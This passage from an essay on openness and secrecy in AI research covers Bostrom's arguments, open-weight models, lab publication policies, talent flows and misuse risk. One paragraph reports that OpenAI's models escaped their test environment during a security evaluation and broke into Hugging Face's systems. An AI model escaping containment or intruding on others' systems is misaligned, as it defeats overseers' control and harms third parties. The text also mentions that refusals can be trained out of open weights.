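But sharing can help small groups. Suppose advanced AI requires three discoveries, and a large lab has a 60% chance of making each one while a small lab has a 20% chance. If each lab must make all three alone, their chances are 21.6% and 0.8%, so the large lab is 27 times as likely to succeed. If the first two discoveries are public, it is only three times as likely. Whether openness favours the small lab depends on whether ideas or chips are scarcer. At present the cost of chips favours large companies. Yet Lambert ranked Moonshot third in July 2026, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google and Meta, despite its far smaller resources.

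Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg worries about someone monopolising AI systems when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control them. Zuckerberg does discuss control, and expects many agents with different goals to restrain one another. Bostrom had questioned this idea nine years earlier. Systems built from the same code may all have the same flaw, and open development makes shared code more likely. Zuckerberg also reasons that if billions of people come to trust their agents, developers must have solved the problem of making AI follow people's goals. But everyday use mostly tests ordinary behaviour, and people could trust an agent for years before it meets a rare situation where it fails.

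### Training the next researchers

Public code lets students learn from working systems and show what they can do. Adam Paszke, for instance, volunteered on Torch7 and later became one of PyTorch's main developers. Bostrom notes that the most capable young researchers have the most to gain from showing their work publicly.

An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) extends this argument to models. It calls open-source software a "shared foundation of knowledge" for generations of American engineers and entrepreneurs, and says the United States now needs a similarly open approach to AI. According to Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights*, Nvidia and Microsoft signed first, OpenAI joined later and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia and Microsoft both earn more when more people run models.

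Students don't need the newest model to learn the basics, however, and companies can train recruits themselves. A student who fine-tunes a downloaded model learns to adapt it, but not how its makers chose the data or fixed a failing training run. Students can learn much more about those skills from releases that include the data and full training recipe, such as OLMo, even when the model is less capable. If only companies taught these skills, fewer people outside them could check their claims or start a competing project.

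### Near-term benefits and a closer race

Bostrom expected more openness to do a little good in the near term, because people could use existing techniques at almost no extra cost, but so much was already public that the gain would be small. He also guessed that a lab that chose to publish more would speed up progress, especially in basic research. He found the effect of a rule that pushed every company to publish harder to judge, because companies might invest less if they couldn't profit from their ideas.

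Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it intensifies competition in the last stage before AI surpasses human abilities. Suppose the leading lab has a working system but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can take that time if its lead is a year, but if its lead is only three months, a less careful competitor would overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Shared algorithms and code bring competitors closer together, and the more of them there are near the front, the more likely one is to go ahead without safeguards.

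OpenAI's decision to slow down in August 2026 is a partial test. During a security evaluation in July, its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). Mozilla estimates the open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at about 4.4 months, which is long enough for a two-week pause but not for six months of work on controls. But Lambert ranked only Anthropic above OpenAI, and Anthropic also keeps its weights private, so secrecy had not given either company a comfortable lead.

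Supporters of openness disagree about how much delay is acceptable. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead incredibly valuable and warns that slowing American releases by one month could let foreign models race ahead. Bostrom feared this competitive pressure. Lambert wants the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, so that society has time to prepare.

Bostrom also reaches different conclusions about different kinds of information:

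| What a lab shares | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, risky close to very advanced AI | Useful techniques spread, but the race becomes closer |
| Safety methods and known risks | Good, if this reveals little else | Other labs can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
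| Goals and governance | Generally good | Competitors have less to fear from a project whose aims they share |

Whether a lab should publish its science and code depends partly on timing. Ideas published many years before the last stage of AI development would probably have spread by then anyway, so a lab could publish early and stop later. But if everyone knows that it can stop, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. The decision also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so faster progress could matter greatly to those alive now. Someone who gives future generations equal weight, however, would accept a long delay to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly.

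### Are free models a form of dumping?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released its weights later that month. Dean Ball, identified in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post on X. He meant that they discourage companies from spending on the computing power for better models. He thought that if open models came to dominate, the state would probably end up providing AI, which he called "full AI communism".

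According to Lambert, strong free models reduce closed labs' profit margins, which leaves the labs less money to reinvest. They also lead investors to expect the labs to be worth less in the long run, which makes it harder to raise new money.

The word "dumping" came from another X user, Haseeb, who was explaining Ball's argument on 18 July. Ball's post does not use the word in the text quoted in *On Kimi K3*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Dumping usually means exporting a product below its cost or its price at home, sometimes to drive out competitors. LeCun replied on X by asking whether releasing Linux had been dumping, and listed many other free technologies, including PyTorch and Llama.

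LeCun's examples are a good reason to reject the label. A steel company that has ruined its competitors can raise its prices, but Moonshot can't start charging for copies that people already have. Moonshot also had an ordinary reason to release K3. Krywko reports that three days after the announcement, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. With public weights, other companies could run the model on their own chips.

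The examples weaken Ball's economic argument less, because it requires only that investors expect lower returns from the next model, not that Moonshot plans to ruin anyone. Mowshowitz accepts that companies often provide free software as infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but doubts that this would be profitable at the current cost of AI. PyTorch's automated tests cost about $18 million a year, while developing one leading model costs hundreds of millions.

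Free weights do not make a model free to use, though. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that computing costs largely determine the price, so open models can't be orders of magnitude cheaper. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader. That price difference puts pressure on closed labs, but they can still charge more for a better product.

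Lambert accepts that open models will slow investment at the leading labs, but he doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Unlike Ball, he welcomes the slowdown, because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities while cheaper models spread through the economy. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the fastest possible progress is desirable, and less about how open models affect investment.

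In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls the whole debate extremely opportunistic and points out that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. But company interests don't predict every position. Ball had supported open-weight models while working in government, and OpenAI signed the letter in favour of them.

### Does the PyTorch precedent apply to models?

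Outsiders can improve PyTorch much more directly than Llama, although LeCun lists the two as the same kind of gift. When an engineer at AMD fixes a fault in PyTorch, everyone can get the fix in the next version. Fine-tuning Llama produces a separate set of weights, and Meta has no reliable way to combine thousands of these into a better Llama. Outsiders' improvements to models mostly reach the original developers as ideas, as when ByteDance published its changes to DeepSeek's training method.

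Open models are also harder to use. PyTorch runs on a laptop, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, all of which normally have to be in memory, even though the model uses only about 104 billion of them for each word or word piece, according to Latent Space (2026). At 8 bits per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller open models avoid this problem but are less capable. In a developer survey reported by Mozilla, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The difficulty developers named most often was the cost of infrastructure and computing, at 27%.

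Zuckerberg's argument about security also fits software better than models. Programmers can often trace a fault in PyTorch to particular lines, correct them and release an update. Nobody can read trillions of weights in the same way, and retraining may remove one fault while introducing another.

PyTorch and Kimi K3 differ most in what their users could do if the original developer stopped work. PyTorch's users could fork the last version, which would remain useful for years. Kimi K3's users could keep their copies too, but keeping up with better models would take an expensive new training run, and they depend on Moonshot or another company to pay for it and release the result. Companies can change their release policies quickly. Alibaba kept its largest models closed until July 2026, when it promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8.

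Users could in principle share the cost of training, as the PyTorch Foundation's members share the cost of testing. Ball says that while he was in government, supporters of open models lobbied for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at subsidised rates and give them away. The Swiss consortium's national model shows that public funding can work on a smaller scale.

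## Withholding research for competitive advantage

Very few public projects can afford to train a leading model, so researchers depend on what companies choose to release. Since 2023 the leading American companies have become more selective. OpenAI stopped explaining how it built its strongest models, Google began delaying papers, and Meta, which had been the most open of the three, no longer releases its best models.

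### OpenAI and Google in 2023

OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The report ran to about 100 pages, mostly test results and safety evaluations. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI disclosed that the model was a Transformer trained to predict the next word or word piece and then adjusted with human feedback. It withheld the model's size and other details of the architecture, the data, the hardware, the amount of computation and the training method, citing competition and safety.

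The Transformer paper gave enough detail for readers with eight GPUs to rebuild the network in a week, but the GPT-4 report didn't even give enough for them to tell whether the model had improved because OpenAI used more chips, better data or a new idea.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so freely, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. His long-term argument was that AI would become too powerful to give away, but he said competition was the more important reason for the time being. Fox Business adds that companies also have a legal motive, since describing their training data in detail may help copyright holders sue them.

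Google had changed its own publication rules a few weeks earlier. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers, according to a Washington Post article that Slashdot (2023) quoted. From then on, researchers could publish a paper only after Google had a chance to use the findings in its products. Google also sped up its product launches.

Suppose Google needs six months to turn a discovery into a product, and OpenAI needs six months from the day it reads the paper. If Google publishes immediately, both products come out at the same time, although only Google paid for the discovery. Waiting to publish until its product comes out gives Google the market to itself for six months. Other scientists then get the paper six months late, and they may wait much longer if the finding is hard to turn into a product.

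### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Two years later the Financial Times reported that the combined lab had made publication harder. Researchers needed several approvals, and generative AI papers that the company considered strategically important had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report. DeepMind blocked some other papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The company replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

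Some of these papers described methods that competitors could use, and others showed Google's Gemini models performing worse than rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

The usual commercial argument for secrecy applies only to papers that describe methods. Hiding a bad test result protects a company's image, but it misleads people who rely on published research. If a lab compares its model with a rival's on 20 tests, wins 10 and publishes only those 10, readers will think its model always wins. The newspaper's sources included three former DeepMind scientists, but nobody outside the company can count the papers it stopped.

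### FAIR's new rules and LeCun's departure

LeCun founded FAIR, Facebook's AI lab, on the condition that it would do open research. The lab produced Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Llama 4, the last of the series, disappointed many users when it came out in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

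FAIR's projects then had to pass a stricter internal review before release. Some employees thought this limited their scientific freedom. LeCun considered stepping down in September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, which cites reporting by The Information. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI units, including FAIR, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

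The new publication rules were only one of Yann LeCun's disagreements with Meta. He was also unhappy that Shengjia Zhao had become chief scientist of the new labs, and he had long argued that large language models were the wrong route to human-level AI, while Meta was spending most of its money on them. He might well have left even if FAIR had kept its old freedom to publish.

### Meta's open and closed models in 2026

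Meta's new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Outsiders could use it in Meta's apps, and a few selected partners could try it through a programming interface. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, points out that Muse Spark was therefore even more closed than the models that OpenAI and Google sold to anyone who paid. According to *Life After Llama*, the change worried the many developers who had built projects on Llama. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

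| Date in 2026 | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Use in Meta's apps, and a preview for selected partners |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | The weights, under a standard open-source licence |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | No weights |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | The weights, under Meta's own licence |

Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop. Meta distilled it from the larger Muse Spark, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

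On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but it took more than two months to do so. In early September it released version 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish those weights too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). By the time Muse Spark Open came out, Meta also had the more capable Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on a general index by about one point. If so, Meta published the weights of version 1.2 only after it had two better models, version 1.3 and Muse Wonder, that it could keep closed.

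Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company released the model because it wants "everyone to have access to the best models". But Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports Wang as saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Wang's statement fits what Meta did in October much better than Zuckerberg's does.

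Wang also expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one until that week. Muse Spark Open is still weaker than the best Chinese models, but Western models usually attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. Meta could therefore attract many users with a model that was no longer its best.

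Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is much more restrictive than Glimmer's. Lambert lists its main conditions:

- A company with revenue above $20 million a month, counted across its whole business, needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in products.
- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Users must follow Meta's list of acceptable uses.
- The conditions also cover the model's outputs and any models that people derive from it.

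Researchers may use the model freely inside their own organisations, but the condition on outputs could still cause trouble when they publish. If a university trains and publishes a small model using 100,000 worked solutions written by Muse Spark Open, Meta's conditions may apply to that model too. No court has yet decided how far such terms reach. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

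Kitson connects the release with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements if they pose no systemic risk. The exemption probably explains little about the release, because it is for truly open-source models, and a model whose licence restricts uses and makes large companies negotiate hardly qualifies.

### Publishing results without the system

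OpenAI went further in separating results from methods in October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

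Biologists couldn't test AlphaFold 3 properly without its code, but a mathematician can check every step of a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proofs, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post "...and the proof is checked in Lean". Mathematicians can use the theorems in their own work as soon as they have checked the proofs.

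But they can't use the model on the next problem or study why it failed on the other 3,600. AI researchers also can't learn how OpenAI trained it. If the training method also works in another field, such as chemistry, only OpenAI can find out soon.

This kind of publication is very attractive to a company because the results bring it attention and perhaps recruits, while giving competitors almost nothing they can copy. Competitors do learn that the feat is possible, which may persuade them to spend more on similar work, but they would have learned as much from a press release.

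### What secrecy protects

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some methods secret. Suppose a lab spends $100 million testing 50 ideas at $2 million each, and only one works. A competitor who reads about that idea can repeat it for $2 million. If this happens every time, the competitor can offer the same product at a lower price, and the lab will eventually have to cut its research.

Dean's complaint to his staff had some basis. The Transformer came from Google, and ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business, depended on it. Arora and colleagues had found that American manufacturers reacted the same way, publishing less after their competitors made more use of their research.

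But Google had also been reading OpenAI's papers, and its BERT model improved on OpenAI's first GPT. Any lab that stops publishing hopes that the others will continue. If they all stop, each keeps its own findings secret but can no longer learn from the others. In the example above, five labs that each test the same 50 ideas in secret spend a total of $500 million to find one method. If they had divided up the ideas and published the results, they would have spent $100 million.

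Secrecy also wouldn't have solved Google's main problem in 2022. Google had understood Transformers longer than anyone, but another company released the first popular chatbot built on them. Google's decision to speed up product launches addressed this problem more directly than its limits on papers did.

Delaying a paper is a compromise that gives the company a head start but still lets the field have the method. Whether a six-month delay is reasonable depends on how quickly the method becomes less useful. After six months, a paper on training language models may be out of date because researchers have moved on to a newer model, while a paper on protein structures would probably be just as useful.

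### Do restrictions drive researchers away?

If scientists value publishing as much as LeCun believed, a lab that restricts it should lose staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired two for each one who left. Over roughly the same period, its share of the ten companies' hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6%.

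Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki counted 29 authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 of whom have left.

These figures can't show that the publication rules caused the departures, because much else changed at the same time. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The engineer complained about product work, which a lab can demand whether or not it lets researchers publish.

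Over the past year, 25% of the people who left DeepMind joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. All three keep their best models closed. Someone who left mainly to publish would more likely have chosen a university, so most of them seem to have cared more about money, shares or a better chance of building the leading model. Another possible explanation is that no leading lab now offers much freedom to publish, so researchers choose between labs on other grounds.

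Comparisons between companies are misleading too, because the ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast a company is growing. According to Zeki, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind. Suppose 10% of staff leave each company every year. To grow that fast, Anthropic has to hire 162 people a year for every 100 on its staff, or about 16 for each person who leaves. DeepMind has to hire 37, or 3.7 for each person who leaves. Growth could therefore explain most of the difference between Anthropic's actual ratio of 22 to 1 and DeepMind's 2 to 1, even if staff were equally happy at both.

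The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also have been unusual, because it comes from the second quarter of 2023, when Google merged its two labs. If Zeki counted anyone who moved over from Google Brain as a new hire, the later fall looks larger than it was.

DeepMind's regional share fell partly because other companies expanded. Hiring across the industry grew by 23% a year, or about 86% in three years. If hiring in this region grew at the same rate, DeepMind would have gone from 49 hires out of 100 to about 35 out of 186. Its number of hires would then have fallen by nearly 30%, much less than its share did.

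A better test would compare teams inside DeepMind, because the embargo targeted generative AI and left many other fields alone. In Zeki's data, specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. Nolan calls the first result a net loss. But two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, so it would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, and only their share of the staff fell. Rival labs were also competing hardest for these specialists, which could explain the pattern without any embargo.

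### How methods get out

Companies can't keep a method secret just by refusing to publish it. People who know it change jobs, others discover it for themselves, and customers can learn about it from a finished model's output.

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors and a leader of Google's Gemini project, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, moved to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Trade secret law forbids departing researchers from taking documents or revealing confidential designs. But an experienced researcher remembers which approaches failed and can steer a new employer away from them without describing anything. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

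Restrictions on publishing partly defeat their purpose if they push some researchers to leave. A senior researcher who joins a competitor may bring knowledge of dozens of methods, whereas a paper would reveal only one.

Independent discovery is common because the leading labs start from the same published research and work on the same problems. FAIR and DeepMind posted their papers on memory networks within a week of each other in 2014. OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how it was trained, and four months later DeepSeek published a way to train a reasoning model. If a competitor has a 10% chance each month of finding a secret method, it has a 47% chance of finding it within six months. With five such competitors working independently, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is 96%.

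A competitor that finds a withheld method may also keep it secret. All the leading labs could eventually use a method that no university has heard of, so secrecy can fail to protect a lab from its rivals while still keeping the method from everyone else. DeepSeek's discovery helped the whole field only because DeepSeek chose to publish it.

Outsiders can also train a model on another model's answers, as Meta did with its own model when it trained Glimmer. A company can pay for thousands of answers from a competitor's model over the internet and train on them, although the terms of service usually forbid this. Competitors could have used the full text of o1's reasoning as training examples. When OpenAI introduced o1, it showed users only a summary of that reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the rest.

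A model that learns this way acquires some of the original's abilities, but its makers don't find out how the original developer produced them. To improve their model the same way, they have to wait for the next closed model.

### How far open models lag behind

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long a company's lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the average at four months, Mozilla at about 4.4, and Hugging Face at two to five.

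Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the best open and closed models on it. The gap averages 8 points and was 5 points on 1 September 2026. Mozilla reports the average as about four months, but converting points into months isn't straightforward. According to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would represent nearly seven months of progress.

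Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the best open one can complete a task of about 7 hours.

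Mozilla also estimates that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. This seems unlikely because many open developers have far fewer chips and some train on closed models' answers. The faster trend probably reflects a few strong releases in a short period. Mozilla describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction, so the 4.4 figure isn't reliable to one decimal place.

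A single average also hides large differences between tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, the open model Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for the best closed model. On professional tasks such as writing reports, it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%.

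The gap also changes with every release. In mid-October, Lambert wondered why the leading Chinese open developers had released nothing stronger since Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had newer closed models, so the gap may have grown since Mozilla measured it.

All these estimates measure a lab's lead from the release of its closed model, but companies often use models internally for some time before that. If a lab has a model for three months before release and an open model matches it 4.4 months after release, the lab has been ahead for 7.4 months. OpenAI had not yet released its mathematics model when the model's results appeared, so by this measure its lead had not yet begun.

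### Why methods can stay secret for longer

An open model can match a closed one without using the same methods. Suppose a closed lab finds a way to train a model with half the usual computation, and four months after the model's release, an open developer reaches the same score by paying for twice as many chips. The open-closed lag is four months, but nobody outside the closed lab knows the method, so the lab can still train its next model with half the usual computation.

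In July 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 performed about as well on many tests. OpenAI had still not published GPT-4's size, data or training method.

Outsiders may understand a method completely but lack the chips to use it at full scale. Most of the groups that repeated DeepSeek's work on R1 were in this position, and their models still lagged behind after they had learned the method.

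Publishing a model's weights doesn't give other researchers all the methods behind it either. When Meta introduced Muse Spark in April, it said that changes to the architecture, training procedure and data selection let it match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can inspect the architecture, because the model won't run without it. But the weights don't show how Meta selected the data or arranged the training, and those choices may account for most of the saving.

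## Publication and misuse

OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, citing both competition and safety. People can use AI to run scams, break into computers or, at worst, develop weapons. But the people who try to stop them read the same papers, so publishing a dangerous finding can either reduce or increase the total harm.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication gives attackers little if they would soon discover the same thing themselves or learn it from one another. It helps defenders a lot if they can turn the knowledge into a fix that quickly reaches the people at risk.

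Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding would cause 100 units of harm if attackers had it and nobody prepared for it. If attackers have an 80% chance of discovering it themselves, the expected harm without publication is 80. Publication makes it certain that they have it, which adds 20. It also alerts defenders, who may or may not be able to do much:

| | A good fix exists | No good fix exists |
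|---|---|---|
| Harm that publication adds | 20 | 20 |
| Harm that publication averts | 50 | 5 |
| Overall effect | 30 less harm | 15 more harm |

Publishing a dangerous finding is worthwhile if there is a good fix, but does more harm than good if there isn't, even when the finding is equally dangerous and easy to rediscover in both cases.

A fix may do little good if people are slow to install it. Suppose publication adds 20 cases of misuse, and the fix would prevent 50 if everyone installed it in time. At least 40% of people would have to do so to offset the added cases. If only 10% did, the fix would prevent 5.

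The 80% should include only the chance that attackers would find the result without any help from researchers. Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose attackers have only a 30% chance of finding the result themselves, and the rest of the 80% comes from the expectation that another lab will publish. Publication by the whole field then adds 70, more than even the good fix averts.

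Software bugs usually fit the left-hand column. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also quite likely to find a bug themselves. Security researchers therefore normally warn the software's maker first and publish soon afterwards.

Many misuses of AI cannot be fixed with a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no software update can change. Locks present a similar problem. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

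Defenders can sometimes use AI to detect AI-generated content, but attackers can learn from the detector. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people recognise such articles. When they filtered out the articles a detector could recognise, the rest were harder to catch, unless they trained the detector on many of the new articles.

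Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from selected examples, so they can't say how large that fraction is. The contrast between the two fields has also weakened, because AI models can now find software flaws. Each flaw may be easy to patch, but a model that finds thousands of them could leave programmers too little time to write the patches.

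### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the larger versions at first because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It chose a staged release, publishing increasingly capable versions over time while watching for harm. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

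*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI's staff monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. They saw people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found no direct misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought news coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

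OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models. At Cornell University, researchers had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story and picked the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time and those of the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real articles. A later experiment without hand-picking found only a small difference between the two largest versions, which made releasing the largest less risky. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, found that GPT-2 could write consistent extremist text after further training on such material.

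OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples came from people and half from the model. It would be much less useful on a real website. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of a site's 10,000 comments and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 of GPT-2's comments and 495 of the people's, so more than four-fifths of the flagged comments would come from people. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to need other clues too, such as how many accounts share an IP address.

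Critics objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 for several reasons. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they carried dangers but argued that researchers needed access to guard against them. Rowan Zellers of the Grover team argued similarly. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest version, to show that withholding it was futile. Gokaslan also pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy too but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

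OpenAI accepted part of this criticism. By November it thought secrecy would no longer stop a motivated group, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions. The Brown copy doesn't prove that the delay was useless, since two capable students could rebuild GPT-2 more easily than most scammers could. The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove that the delay worked either, because OpenAI couldn't see what private groups were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Most would-be abusers may have found the model too unreliable, since it still needed human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently.

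### Frameworks, papers and weights

A release most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Among attackers, as among researchers, a paper mainly helps strong teams, while code and weights help people with less skill or money.

Releasing PyTorch adds very little risk on this view. It contains no dangerous discovery, and an attacker who couldn't use it could switch to TensorFlow or JAX. If attackers have a 99% chance of managing without PyTorch, releasing it adds only 1 in the example above, and defenders get the same tool. It is less clear whether every lab should have kept its framework private. Attackers would then have found AI much harder to use, but so would everyone else, including the people who build detectors and study models for flaws.

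A paper about a general training method falls in between. DeepSeek's paper on R1 let other labs reproduce the method, but a criminal with one laptop could do little with it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this protection may be temporary, because others often release code and simpler tools based on a paper.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how publishing a model's weights changes what the developer can do about misuse. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and block accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it normally can't see how people use their copies, and it can't recall them.

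Safeguards are weaker in open-weight models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove those refusals with further training. Some closed models have a similar weakness if customers can fine-tune them, although the company can still monitor what its customers do.

The size of the largest open models provides some protection against misuse. Few people have the 35 or so GPUs that Kimi K3 needs, so most would use it through a hosting company, which could monitor requests. But a well-funded group could rent or buy its own hardware, and smaller models run on ordinary computers.

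### Measuring marginal risk

Knowing that someone could misuse a model doesn't tell a developer whether to release it, because a web search or a closed model might serve the same purpose. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* lists the six steps of their test. For emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, the steps might look like this:

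1. Specify the threat, including who would send the emails and to whom.
2. Estimate how much harm such emails already do without open-weight models.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and logins that require a second code.
4. Look for evidence that open weights make the emails more numerous or more successful.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the additional emails.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

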